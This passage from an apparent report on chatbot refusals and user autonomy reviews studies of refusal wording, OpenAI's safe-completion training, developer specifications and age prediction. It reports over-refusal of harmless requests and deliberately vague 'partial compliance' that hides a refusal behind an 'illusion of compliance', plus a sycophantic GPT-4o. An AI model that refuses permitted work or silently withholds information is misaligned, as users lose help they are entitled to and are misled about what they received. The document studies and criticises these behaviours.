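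| Intervention | B | C | Probability of risk needed | Total benefit minus total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offering a helpline | 20 | 1 | 4.8% | +17,015 |
| Ending the conversation | 20 | 10 | 33.3% | −72,850 |

If the detector and the benefit to people at risk are the same, offering the helpline is worthwhile, but ending the conversation does far more harm than good. Assuming equal benefit probably overstates how much ending the conversation helps, since people at risk may feel abandoned or lose the only place where they were talking about their problems.

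Someone who believed that ending conversations saved lives could reasonably set B much higher, and in this example any value above 74 units would justify ending the conversation. But the provider would then have to show that this saves more lives than offering the helpline and continuing to talk, and there is no good evidence that it does.

Researchers who study suicide prediction have reached similar conclusions about false alarms. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* argues that a prediction model can be worth using even if most of its warnings are wrong, so long as the benefit to the people it correctly identifies outweighs the burden on the others. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* (Seyedsalehi and Fazel, 2024) adds that the accuracy required depends on the intervention that follows a warning. It cites a US primary care study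 that estimated when acting on a warning would be cost-effective. A safety plan with telephone calls met that standard if at least 0.8 per cent of the patients flagged would otherwise attempt suicide. For cognitive behavioural therapy, which takes more resources, the threshold was 1.7 per cent.

Real detectors may be much worse than the imaginary one, which is 90 times as likely to flag a person at risk as anybody else. In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, a review of many prediction tools, the equivalent figure was between 6 and 10. A chatbot should do better, because recognising what somebody has just typed is easier than predicting what people will do, which is the task of those tools. But if its detector were only 10 times as likely to flag a person at risk as anybody else, the chance that a flagged person was at risk would drop to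 1.5 per cent, with about 67 unneeded interventions for each needed one. At the values in the table, even the helpline would no longer be worthwhile.

A provider can respond to flagged users according to their individual risk. The 11.9 per cent is an average, and someone who has described a plan and a date is far more likely to be in danger than someone who quoted a bleak song lyric. Seyedsalehi and Fazel recommend estimating each person's probability of risk instead of sorting people into high and low groups. A chatbot could then ask a gentle question at a low probability, offer a helpline at a higher one, and reserve more intrusive measures for people who are very likely to be in danger.

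### What the rule leaves out

The rule addresses mistakes about who is at risk, but not whether a provider may override someone who knows they are at risk. If p is 100 per cent, the rule supports any intervention with some benefit, because C counts only the burden on people who are not at risk. It would therefore allow a chatbot to refuse the person fasting for religious reasons, who is certainly at risk but has chosen to be. Feinberg would object that no amount of benefit justifies this. A provider can partly meet his objection by counting people as at risk only when they are in danger and their choice is not voluntary enough. The provider would then be using the rule for soft paternalism, which Feinberg accepted.

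B and C are also hard to quantify. Nixon and colleagues acknowledge that the costs of a medical decision are often impossible to measure on one scale, and suggest using the rule to work out how unequal those costs would have to be to justify the decision. A provider may not know how bad an unwanted helpline message is, but it can likewise ask whether 7.4 of them are worse than one missed chance to help.

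The totals also don't show how unevenly the interruptions fall on users. The game designer who works with the word "suicide" every day may see hundreds of unneeded helpline messages while most users see none. Someone who sees the same message that often will learn to ignore it, possibly even when they need it. Seyedsalehi and Fazel describe the same danger among doctors, who can develop "alarm fatigue". Users may also learn which words set off the detector and avoid them, which would make it less accurate for the people it is meant to find.

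The benefit is the most uncertain quantity. Seyedsalehi and Fazel knew of no study testing whether using a suicide prediction model improved patients' lives, and the evidence on chatbots' safeguards is no better. Offering a helpline can be justified on weak evidence because it burdens users so little. A provider that wants to end conversations or withhold answers from adults should first have to show that doing so helps.

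Somebody also has to choose the values. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions have the standing to decide what is good for people. At present, companies usually decide, and they may set B too high because they fear lawsuits, or too low because they profit from long conversations. Outsiders could check for either bias if companies published how many people each safeguard flagged, how many of those were in danger, and what happened to them afterwards.

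## Does the wording of a refusal change how users take it?

In the experiments that have compared styles of refusal, people were least satisfied with a flat "I can't answer that." Adding a reason made them only slightly happier. They were much more satisfied when the chatbot gave them part of what they asked for, but in the larger of the two main experiments, it did so without saying that it was holding anything back.

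Wester, Schrills and colleagues (*As an AI language model, I cannot*, 2024) ran two early studies, one on requests that a chatbot lacked the technical ability to meet and one on requests that a policy ruled out. They compared a brief denial with three other styles, which they called factual, diverting and opinionated. Participants found the brief denial more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant, and they generally appreciated the diverting style.

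### Five ways to answer the same request

Mingqian Zheng and colleagues adapted some of these styles for *Let Them Down Easy!*, in which 480 people in the United States each rated eight responses. Participants used four chatbots, which covered dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. With each chatbot, they picked two topics from a list and received a ready-made request on each, one with a harmless motive and the other with a malicious one.

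One request was for ways to make a fire without matches. In the harmless version, the participant was preparing for a camping trip. In the malicious version, they were planning a crime in a remote area and might need to burn the evidence. The table shows how a chatbot could answer in each of the five styles. These examples only illustrate the definitions of the styles, and participants read responses that GPT-4o wrote following those definitions.

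| Response | What the chatbot does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | Declines without a reason | "I can't answer that." |
| Explained refusal | Declines and gives a reason | "I can't help with that, because someone could use the information to start a dangerous fire." |
| Redirection | Declines, then offers something related | "I can't explain how to light a fire, but I can suggest ways to keep warm at a campsite." |
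| Partial compliance | Gives general information and does not mention withholding anything | "People have long made fire with friction, sparks or sunlight. Results depend on the materials and the weather." |
| Full compliance | Gives a specific, usable answer | "Scrape a ferrocerium rod with a steel edge so that the sparks land on dry tinder, then add small twigs." |

Every participant saw each of the first four styles once and full compliance four times. The chatbots answered the harmless requests in full and refused the malicious ones for half of the participants, and did the reverse for the other half.

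The next table shows how far each style fell short of full compliance on seven-point scales. For frustration, a higher number is worse.

| Response | Satisfaction | Helpfulness | Transparency | Frustration | How far the chatbot seemed to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial compliance | −1.41 | −1.42 | −0.94 | +1.11 | −1.34 |
| Redirection | −2.74 | −2.79 | −1.77 | +2.27 | −3.13 |
| Explained refusal | −2.68 | −3.08 | −1.10 | +2.31 | −3.39 |
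| Direct refusal | −3.45 | −3.68 | −2.63 | +2.85 | −4.18 |

Partial compliance did less than half as much damage as a direct refusal on every measure. It recovered about three-fifths of the satisfaction lost to a direct refusal, while giving a reason and offering something related each recovered only about a fifth. How a chatbot phrases a refusal therefore makes some difference, but it matters more whether the user gets any information on the subject they asked about.

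### Did the user's motive matter?

Participants liked full compliance best even when pretending to have a malicious motive. They also judged it more ethically appropriate than any refusal. The style of response explained about 22 per cent of the variation in these ethical judgments, while the motive explained almost none.

Zheng and colleagues find it worrying that people react well when a chatbot helps with a malicious request. But the requests were very mild. They included "How do vaccines work?" and a question about the benefits of a balanced diet, which was malicious only because the participant was supposed to be writing a misleading advertisement. Few people would think a chatbot should refuse to explain vaccines, whatever purpose they had been told to imagine.

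The paper also reports that people with malicious motives reacted worse to refusals than people with harmless ones, but its statistical model cannot establish this. The chatbots refused harmless requests only in one group of participants and malicious requests only in the other, so the model cannot separate the effect of motive from the effect of group. Adding up the model's figures for each combination does give usable averages, and in these, direct refusals had the opposite pattern. Compared with a full answer to a harmless request, a direct refusal lowered satisfaction by about 3.9 points when the motive was harmless and 3.3 when it was malicious. Partial compliance lowered it by about 1.6 points in both cases.

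That pattern is easier to believe, since a camper has more reason to be offended by a refusal than someone trying to burn evidence. But the participants were only playing these roles, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check whether participants stayed in them. People pretending to need an answer lose nothing when the chatbot withholds it, so real users may be less content with a partial answer than these participants were.

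The experiment also ended each conversation after one response. A real camper who read that fire "depends on the materials" would ask which materials, and the chatbot would then have to answer, refuse or be vague again. All participants lived in the United States and about 95 per cent were native or fluent speakers of English, so people elsewhere may react differently. The requests were also mild, so the experiment is good evidence about over-refusal, where a chatbot withholds something harmless, but provides little evidence about how people react when the missing information is dangerous.

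### Why chatbots seldom gave partial answers

Zheng and colleagues also tested which refusal styles nine models used when not told which to prefer. The models, which included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several open-weight models, responded to 45 of the study's own requests and 440 others that looked harmful but could be harmless in context. Models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family were the most likely to refuse directly, and Claude tended to redirect. Partial compliance was less common than the other kinds of refusal, especially when the request came with a malicious motive.

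One possible reason is how chatbots are trained. Developers often train a chatbot to give responses that score well with a separate model, called a reward model. Zheng and colleagues had five reward models and GPT-4o score all five styles, and partial compliance often came last. Several of the models scored direct refusals highest when the motive was malicious, though participants had liked direct refusals least.

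This may partly explain why the chatbots rarely gave partial answers, but the study did not show that developers had used these reward models to train the chatbots. A low score is also not necessarily a mistake, because a deliberately vague paragraph is a poor answer to a harmless question and an unnecessary risk if the question is dangerous. The reward models also disagreed with one another, and two of them ranked full compliance first on the harmful-looking requests regardless of motive.

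Newer models still seldom give part of what a user asks for, at least when the request is plainly harmful. Li and colleagues found partial compliance in only 4 per cent of responses from their 16 models. They counted a response as partial if it delivered a recognisable part of the task, a stricter test than whether it offered general information. Their figure also comes from prompts about subjects such as violent crime, where there may be no part a chatbot can safely provide. Models did not comply with 95 per cent of prompts about violent crime, but the figure was only 47 per cent for prompts seeking specialised advice, such as medical or legal help.

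### Is a vague answer honest?

Partial compliance's strength in the experiment was that it concealed the refusal, which is also what makes it objectionable. Zheng and colleagues defined it as "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete", and instructed GPT-4o not to say it was refusing part of the request or limiting its response. They call the result "an illusion of compliance".

Partial answers seem to have created an illusion of compliance. Participants rated them only 1.34 points below full answers for how far the chatbot had complied, while they rated direct refusals more than four points below full answers. They also rated partial answers slightly higher for transparency than refusals that gave a reason. The question asked how transparent the chatbot seemed about its decisions on what to disclose, even though partial answers were designed to conceal such a decision. Nobody told participants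 what was missing before they gave their ratings.

A user who does not know that information is missing may draw the wrong conclusion from a vague answer. Someone who asks how much of a medicine is dangerous and reads that "it depends on many factors" may decide that no firm limit exists. If the chatbot said it was withholding a figure, they could ask a pharmacist. Zheng and colleagues argue that partial compliance acknowledges users' autonomy. But partial compliance, like a silent switch of models, gives users no reason to look elsewhere.

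Users may also feel worse about the concealment once they discover it. The woman who told Tang and colleagues that gentle refusals were "camouflaged" thought they could feel kinder to people new to chatbots. After longer use, she learned to recognise the stock phrases and felt they "pollute" the voice of something that was supposed to support her. An experiment with one response per request would not detect this change.

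An openly partial answer would give the same general information and add a sentence such as "I've left out the exact steps because they could help someone start a dangerous fire." The experiment did not include this option. Redirection comes closest. It did much worse than partial compliance, but it both tells users that the chatbot is refusing and gives them information on a different subject. The results therefore cannot show how much of the appeal of partial compliance came from the useful content and how much from hiding the refusal.

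The content of an answer may matter more than its wording. Arena's voters judged ethical refusals far more harshly than answers with an ethical disclaimer, so people can tolerate an unwelcome sentence if they also get help. An answer that openly leaves something out would probably score somewhat lower at first than one that hides the omission, because users would know what they were missing. A company that cares about honesty should accept the lower score.

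The same problem arises with excuses. The woman who disliked camouflaged refusals preferred a message she had seen in Replika, in which the chatbot apologised and claimed to be "still learning how to talk about this topic". This blames the chatbot, and so avoids the moral language that many users resent. But the excuse is false if the chatbot could discuss the topic and the company had forbidden it. In that case, a truthful message such as "The company that runs me doesn't allow this" would spare the user's feelings almost as well.

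A chatbot can sometimes avoid refusing by asking a question first. The man who felt infantilised after mentioning that alcohol now made him tired suggested that a chatbot could state what it thought he meant and ask, "Am I right?" He would presumably have replied that he was talking about getting older and did not want medical advice. A mental health professional interviewed by Tang and colleagues said that clinicians ask people with suicidal thoughts whether they have a plan and the means and intention to carry it out. The answers help clinicians decide how far to intervene. A chatbot has to take the answers on trust, so this works better for protecting the user than for stopping someone who has a reason to lie.

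### Safe completion

OpenAI has tried to train models to give useful answers that leave out the dangerous part. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains why. Earlier models learned to either answer or refuse a request, largely according to what the user seemed to intend. This works for openly malicious requests but poorly for dual-use ones, where the same information has both harmless and harmful uses. OpenAI's shorter summary of the same title gives the example of someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. They may be preparing for the Fourth of July or trying to build explosives.

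Yuan and colleagues put a technical question of this kind to o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had trained to refuse. When the question read like an engineering exercise, o3 answered with specific components and calculations. When they asked for the same facts more bluntly, it replied, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." So a model with this older training could refuse a legitimate user who phrased a request poorly and help a dangerous one who phrased it well.

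Safe completion judges the response instead. The model first learns from examples to choose between three kinds of response: a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal with a brief reason and an alternative. It then practises on further requests, and receives a reward for each response of

r = h × s

where h is how helpful the response is and s is how well it follows the safety rules, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A serious violation makes s zero, and a minor one lowers it by less. The values below are invented to show how this works for a dual-use question.

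| Response | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Reward (h × s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions that seriously break the rules | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detailed answer with a minor violation | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| General explanation with safer alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

Under the old method, a bare refusal could get full marks if the model should refuse the request. Under the new method, it gets very few, because multiplying the safety and helpfulness scores means a response needs both to score well. A response can count as helpful by doing what the user asked or by serving their underlying goals, for example with a good alternative or a "transparent, well-reasoned" refusal.

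OpenAI also changed its rules on wrongdoing to suit this method. The old rules required the model to refuse requests for advice on doing something illegal. Under the new rules, the test is whether the answer would make harm materially easier. The model can therefore describe car thieves' best-known methods in broad terms but cannot give a working procedure. It should still refuse a user who states an intention to hurt someone, as in the example of the spherical bomb.

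GPT-5's response to the fireworks question openly declined, unlike the partial compliance that Zheng and colleagues tested, so they would probably have classified it as a redirection. GPT-5 apologised, listed the kinds of detail it would not provide, and said that they could enable harmful or unsafe use. It then directed the user to safety standards, a licensed professional and the manufacturer's data, and offered a circuit template without numbers, which the user could complete from that data. A user with a permit learns from this response what is missing and where to get it.

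The reward does not guarantee this openness. A transparent refusal scores well, but so could a vague answer that seems helpful. Developers who want models to disclose what they leave out would do better to make disclosure a separate requirement.

### Does safe completion work?

Yuan and colleagues tested safe completion on about 9,000 anonymised, safety-related requests from ChatGPT users. In one comparison, they trained two models that differed only in their safety training. The model trained with safe completion responded more safely to dual-use requests and about as safely as the other model to harmless and malicious ones. Its safe responses were also more helpful, slightly for harmless and dual-use requests and by more than a point on a four-point scale for malicious ones.

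That last gain is partly a result of the scale, on which a flat refusal automatically scored 1 and a response that offered only safety information scored 2. Any model that added some advice to its refusals would therefore look more helpful, even if someone with a malicious purpose didn't want the advice.

Human reviewers also preferred safe completion. OpenAI showed them pairs of responses to 2,000 requests about illegal behaviour, without naming the models. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30 per cent, with the rest tied. They considered 90 per cent of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87 per cent of the refusal-trained model's. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3, but it was also newer and more capable, so safe completion may explain only part of that advantage.

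The new method's failures were usually less dangerous. Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-5 and o3 on 620 requests related to biological risks. Of the responses that broke the rules, 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's could have caused moderate or serious harm, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's. One would expect this from a model that has learned to leave out detail, since even its mistakes tend to be general.

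These results are good, but they come from the company that developed the method. The reviewers were also judging answers to other people's requests. A reviewer can appreciate a sensible list of standards for fireworks, but a user who has to set up a display that evening may notice only that the numbers are missing. OpenAI did not report whether the users who made the requests were less angry, or whether they went elsewhere.

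OpenAI used safe completion throughout the GPT-5 family, according to its system card. By October 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec listed "refusal or safe completion" as the possible responses to instructions that the assistant should not simply follow. Other developers seem to take a similar approach. Yuan and colleagues note that Anthropic had described preferring responses that were both within its rules and more helpful when it trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Li and colleagues count the safer alternatives that many recent models offer as safe completion. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a variation in which the model still clearly refuses but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives. This would suit users who want to know when they have reached a limit.

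### What wording cannot fix

A partial answer that gives only general information may help least the users with the best reasons for wanting specific details. A beginner who asks about fireworks may learn a lot from a summary of the safety standards, but a licensed operator already knows the standards and needs specific figures.

Better wording also does little for someone who wanted to keep talking. Some of the people Tang and colleagues interviewed felt that the chatbot had withdrawn its support whether it refused bluntly or gently. One suggested a "listening mode", in which users could go on writing about a difficult subject while the chatbot limited its own replies. This would change the chatbot's behavior as well as its wording, and it might help people who mainly want to express themselves, but it would not be enough for someone in immediate danger.

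Wording also matters less when refusals are frequent. Participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment saw each kind of refusal only once, and Nahar and colleagues' experiment suggests that explanations help mainly when refusals are rare. Refusing some questions also did not make the chatbot's other answers seem more accurate, as it might have if people had taken the refusals as a sign of care. A biologist whose model refuses to help with most of their work will get little comfort from a well-phrased explanation each time. They need fewer refusals, or a way to show that their work is legitimate.

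## What do developers tell their assistants about autonomy, and what can users adjust?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's written rules support adults' autonomy more often than users' complaints suggest. OpenAI tells its models to avoid paternalism, and Anthropic tells Claude to lean towards letting adults risk their own safety in legal activities. Users have little control over how a model applies these rules, because most settings change a chatbot's manner rather than what it will help with.

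### An adult's choice against their own welfare

In the October 2026 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI warns against two opposite mistakes. One is following instructions too literally or trying too hard to win immediate approval. The other is privately deciding what somebody "really" wants, which OpenAI describes, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, as the model "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". OpenAI wants the model to point out what the user may have overlooked and then leave the decision to them. For example, the model can suggest that somebody may later regret sending an angry email, but it must not act as though they had already decided against sending it.

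The new edition of OpenAI's Model Spec similarly tells the model not to turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site. If a user who has said they want to learn a skill asks the model to do the work for them, the model should briefly explain the trade-off and let the user choose between handing over the task and working on it together. This rule settles an ambiguity in OpenAI's broader aim, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability "to understand, choose and act for themselves". A model could pursue that aim by refusing to write a student's essay, but the rule leaves that decision to the student.

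OpenAI has been less willing to let users decide about emotional dependence. In October 2025, it added a rule against behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. The rule is root-level, so nobody in a conversation can override it, not even an informed adult who wants an all-absorbing companion. Under the 2026 edition, the model should encourage contact with other people as far as this fits the user's goals, and should not replace the user's relationships.

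In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate wishes. Anthropic also criticises needless caveats, unrequested moralising, and assuming bad intent on little evidence. If a legal activity endangers only the person asking, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favour their autonomy.

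If an adult asks for a plan to fast for ten days, OpenAI's model should, under the company's rules, mention any danger the person seems to have missed and then respect their decision. Under Anthropic's rules, Claude should probably help too.

The documents differ more on doubtful cases, such as a user who denies having an eating disorder but mentions having recently lost a lot of weight. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. OpenAI's model would have to determine which rule applied, while Claude would have to judge how much the weight loss strengthened the case for protecting the user. Rules make a model's behaviour easier to predict, and a user who thinks a refusal was wrong can point to the rule it broke. Judgement works better in cases nobody foresaw but is harder for outsiders to check. Mowshowitz also complains that many of OpenAI's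 new examples have obvious answers, so they teach the model little about difficult cases.

Other companies' published material is less useful on this question. Lipphardt and colleagues describe Google's and OpenAI's usage policies as covering prohibited categories and safety procedures. In May 2025, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. Users can learn from a list of forbidden topics that a chatbot should refuse to help build a bomb, but not what it should do for an informed adult who wants to take a legal risk.

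A good rule helps only if the model follows it, and *SpecEval* (2025) found significant gaps between developers' specifications and their models' behaviour. One of its examples is the flattering version of GPT-4o, which broke a rule against sycophancy that OpenAI had already published.

### Who can change which rule

OpenAI's ranking of instructions determines how much of a model's behaviour a user can change. The root rules, at the top, cover topics such as weapons of mass destruction and child abuse. In the 2025 edition, OpenAI told the model to do nothing if two root rules conflicted.

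Only OpenAI can set or change system-level rules, which may vary with the product and the user's age. For teenagers, OpenAI puts safety first even when it conflicts with other goals. It also doesn't want the model to condescend to them or treat them as adults.

Businesses that build on the model rank next in authority. A weight-loss company, for example, could tell the model never to discuss fasts of more than a day, and its customers could not reverse that. Businesses can also loosen some of OpenAI's defaults. Users can change some other defaults by explicitly asking, unless the business has ruled it out. OpenAI prefers to put as many instructions as possible in the weakest group, the guidelines, which context can override without an explicit request. It says this is partly to avoid paternalism.

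OpenAI sometimes moves rules between levels. According to Mowshowitz, in October 2026 it moved its rule on the side effects of a model's actions from root to user level. Users can now explicitly override the rule, although Mowshowitz cites an assessment from Anthropic's model Opus that the change made no practical difference.

The ranking puts a business's wishes above those of the person using its chatbot. OpenAI defends this by arguing that businesses with "overly restrictive rules" will be less competitive in an open market. That is plausible for a writing app whose customers can cancel, but much less so for a chatbot chosen by an employer, a school or an insurer, because its users aren't the ones paying for it.

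Users may also not know that a business has added instructions. Anthropic's constitution partly addresses this by saying that, whatever a business has told Claude, it should be willing to tell users what it cannot help with, even if it cannot explain why, so they can look elsewhere. The weight-loss company's customer would still not get a plan for the fast, but would know to ask another chatbot or a doctor.

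### Are consumer apps stricter than developer services?

People can use the same model through a company's chat website or through its API, which lets developers connect their own software to the model. Lipphardt and colleagues tested whether the websites were stricter than the APIs. In one week of October 2025, they put 100 sensitive questions and statements to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash through both routes. The topics were religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality, and a mixed group that included violence and drugs.

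In their abstract, Lipphardt and colleagues misleadingly report that the websites moderated 18 per cent of responses, compared with 9 per cent for Gemini's API and 13 per cent for ChatGPT's. GPT-4o compared each website response with the matching API response and judged which was more moderated, so the 18 per cent is how often it judged the website stricter, not how often the website withheld or softened something. Two of the researchers and another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged the same pairs. The table shows how many of the 100 pairs each judge found more moderated on the website and how many on the API. The rest were equally moderated or not moderated at all.

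| Judge | Gemini: website stricter | Gemini: API stricter | ChatGPT: website stricter | ChatGPT: API stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

All three judges leaned the same way but disagreed greatly about the size of the difference. The researchers found no difference in 90 of the Gemini pairs and 96 of the ChatGPT pairs. GPT-4o's results are not lopsided enough to rule out chance. Claude's results are lopsided enough, but it agreed with the researchers on only 14 per cent of the ChatGPT cases. In a fourth method, a small model classified each response separately. By this measure, ChatGPT's website was far stricter than its API (86 per cent of responses moderated, compared with 26 per cent), while Gemini's website was slightly more lenient than its API (78 per cent, compared with 89 per cent).

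The two routes also differed in ways unrelated to limits. ChatGPT's responses were about twice as long on its website as through its API, which left more room for caveats. The researchers could give the API an instruction in a separate system prompt, but on the websites they had to paste it in front of each question. The researchers also included no harmless questions for comparison.

Some differences were in warnings rather than refusals. When asked about depictions of the prophet, Gemini's API gave detailed history, while its website added prominent content warnings. A historian might find the warnings irritating but would still get an answer.

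Lipphardt and colleagues argue that the companies have created a two-tier system that favours people who can program and pay usage fees. If the websites really are stricter, companies may trust developers more because developers have accounts, accept business terms and can add their own safeguards. The companies may also be protecting their reputations on the sites the public uses. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the differences were deliberate. Developers do not always get more freedom, though. *RefusalBench* found that biology prompts were much more likely to be refused through Anthropic's developer service than through other providers.

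The complaint about secrecy is stronger. Lipphardt and colleagues write that neither company discloses different policies for the two routes. OpenAI had said publicly that it might vary its rules by product, but a user cannot tell from this whether the same question would get a fuller answer elsewhere.

### Tone settings and warnings

ChatGPT users can choose a base style and tone, and adjust characteristics such as warmth and emoji use. These settings help people who find the chatbot cold or preachy. They cannot help a novelist whose scene the model will not write, because customisation can change only the guidelines, which are the weakest rules. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI removed most of the detailed style instructions from the 2026 edition of its Model Spec and left style to users' preferences.

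A warmth setting is riskiest for people who are already dependent on the chatbot. They have the most reason to turn it up, and in some of the experiments on flattery, people preferred the chatbot that served them worse. A provider could reduce this risk by separating warmth from agreement, so that a friendly chatbot still tells users when they are wrong.

There is little evidence on how many people use these settings. OpenAI describes them in its release notes but gives no usage figures. It cited the settings as a reason for retiring GPT-4o, but the protest over the retirement suggests the settings did not give that model's admirers what they wanted.

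Defaults affect far more people than optional settings do, because most users probably never open the menu. In March 2026, OpenAI updated ChatGPT to reduce unnecessary caveats and dead ends for everyone, and said the change reflected user feedback. Defaults can also depend on what people pay. An October update made GPT-6 less flattering on the free and cheaper plans but didn't change the main model on the Plus and Pro plans, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. The release note gives no reason for the difference.

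Letting users turn off warnings would address a narrower complaint, such as that of the game designer whose achievements keep triggering helpline messages. But it would be dangerous for someone who turned them off while well and became suicidal months later, or for someone who didn't know that two medicines interact. For personal struggles, Anthropic's constitution offers a sensible compromise by letting users ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help, provided there are no signs of risk.

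Memory could make a switch less necessary. 日本時事新聞 reports that under OpenAI's new rules, the model should carry over preferences and corrections from earlier conversations so that users do not have to repeat them. The game designer would then have to explain the achievements only once. The model must also distinguish what a user has told it from what it has inferred. Otherwise, a chatbot that wrongly guessed that a user was depressed might still be offering them helplines months later.

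Most users would probably care very little about a setting for warnings, though a few would care a great deal. Arena voters were fairly tolerant of an ethical disclaimer when it came with an answer, so someone who sees one warning a month has little reason to look for the setting.

### Notices and appeals

A notice tells users when the provider has changed something, such as which model is answering them. In the 2025 dispute over safety routing, one complaint was that ChatGPT named the active model only when asked. This fits poorly with OpenAI's commitment that October to be more open when it adapts a model's behaviour "in significant ways". Wu's data suggest that users want openness, since calls for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility were the most common kind of demand in the #keep4o posts.

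Telling someone in distress that their conversation now needs a safer model could hurt them. If they have just described feeling worthless, the message may seem to confirm it. A small label under each reply that names the model, and gives the reason when tapped, would reduce this risk. No experiment has settled which wording is best, but OpenAI could easily compare several.

Users also need to know when a setting stops working. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time its model spent thinking at two settings and accidentally shortened a third, "Extended". It restored Extended on 4 February, so for more than three weeks people who had asked for more careful answers got less thinking than they had chosen. The mistake affected speed rather than safety, and OpenAI published an explanation, but the same thing could happen to a setting that somebody relies on for protection.

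An appeal lets a user challenge a particular decision. It would address complaints about over-refusal and unfair treatment, and there is plenty of informal demand for it. In Kireyev's logs, most users who wrote again after a refusal still wanted the same answer, so if the same model decided appeals on the spot, the process would reward persistence as well as good reasons.

A human reviewer would be harder to wear down but slower. The game designer might be able to wait a day, but someone who needs to know tonight whether two medicines are safe together could not. Review also reduces privacy. The disabled woman in Tang and colleagues' study, who feared that a crisis line would call the police, would probably not want an employee to read her conversation, and people like her might accept a mistaken refusal rather than appeal. Companies would still learn from the appeals they did get. If reviewers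 reversed most refusals about fictional violence but few about weapons, the company would know that the model was misapplying its rule on fictional violence.

Approval in advance can spare a user repeated appeals. Releasebot reproduces OpenAI's October 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Rosalind Research, a version of GPT-6 for life sciences research with safeguards designed for biological work. It is available to a limited set of customers, and OpenAI must approve both the organisation and the individual users. This could give biologists a way to show that their work is legitimate, which ordinary chatbots lack. But a retired scientist or a student at a small college may not belong to an approved organisation, and will still depend on how the ordinary model interprets each request. Approval mostly puts people outside the conversation at risk, because a dishonest researcher could use the extra help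 to hurt others.

Approval makes less sense for the ten-day fast. An employer can confirm that someone works as a biologist, and proof of age can show that someone is an adult, but nobody can certify that an adult has thought carefully about fasting.

### Limits that users set for themselves

A limit that a user chooses in advance answers the complaint about paternalism most directly, because the user has consented to it. 日本時事新聞 describes an example from OpenAI's new rules. A user who earlier asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake. The rules prohibit both ordering the cake straight away, which ignores the earlier request, and flatly refusing, which gives that request too much weight. In the approved reply, the model asks whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would rather wait a little before deciding.

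The question is a good response when a user wants cake, because it reminds them of their own plan and takes a few seconds. Cox and colleagues' experiment suggests that a polite reminder works better than an order.

In the 2025 edition of its ranking of instructions, OpenAI told the model that a later instruction replaces an earlier one from the same source if the two conflict. This makes it hard for users to set limits that they can't later override. Somebody who cannot stop talking to a chatbot at night could set a limit, then reply that tonight is an exception. The new example softens this by having the model ask a question, but the model still follows the user's latest answer.

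A limit that users set for themselves can still harm them. A person with an eating disorder might ask a chatbot to stop them ordering dessert, and a chatbot that complied would reinforce the disorder. The model should treat a self-imposed limit as evidence of what the user wants, not as proof that the limit is good for them. Users can also choose a trusted contact, whom OpenAI may alert if it finds signs of serious risk. A controlling partner could pressure someone into naming them, and OpenAI might then alert that partner when the person is especially vulnerable.

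Some of the people Zhu and colleagues studied were trying to give up chatbots, so there is probably demand for this kind of help. But a setting inside the chatbot might not work, since people who are trying to quit may prefer to delete the app.

A company that wanted to offer a firmer limit would have to put it in a setting outside the conversation, which the model could not switch off on request. OpenAI's ranking of instructions already has a suitable level, because users cannot override system-level rules. OpenAI could let adults choose a closing time or a daily maximum, and apply any loosening of the limit only after a delay. Someone who set ChatGPT in the afternoon to close at midnight could still change the setting that night, but the change would not take effect until the next day. The setting would need an exception so that someone in crisis at 2 a.m. could still reach a helpline through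 the app.

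## Can a company give adults more freedom and still protect minors?

Chatbots refuse some requests from adults only because they cannot tell an adult from a fifteen-year-old. A company that could tell them apart could keep strict limits for minors and relax them for adults. OpenAI has been working on this since 2025, but so far it has released only the version with strict limits.

Altman (2025), in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, wrote that ChatGPT should, for example, flirt with adults who ask it to and help them write a story that depicts a suicide, but that it should do neither for teenagers. If a teenager seemed suicidal, OpenAI would try to reach the parents. If it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent, it would contact the authorities.

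This plan would address many of the complaints from novelists and from the game designer who kept seeing helplines. But Altman added that OpenAI would "play it safe" and treat anyone whose age was in doubt as under 18, so only adults whom OpenAI recognises as adults would benefit.

### How ChatGPT decides who is an adult

In January 2026, OpenAI began rolling out age prediction, which uses account and usage signals to estimate whether a user is a minor, without asking for proof of age. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals including how long the account has existed, when the person is usually active, how they use ChatGPT and what age they gave. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics they talk about. Each signal is a weak clue; for example, someone who is never online during school hours may be a pupil or a teacher.

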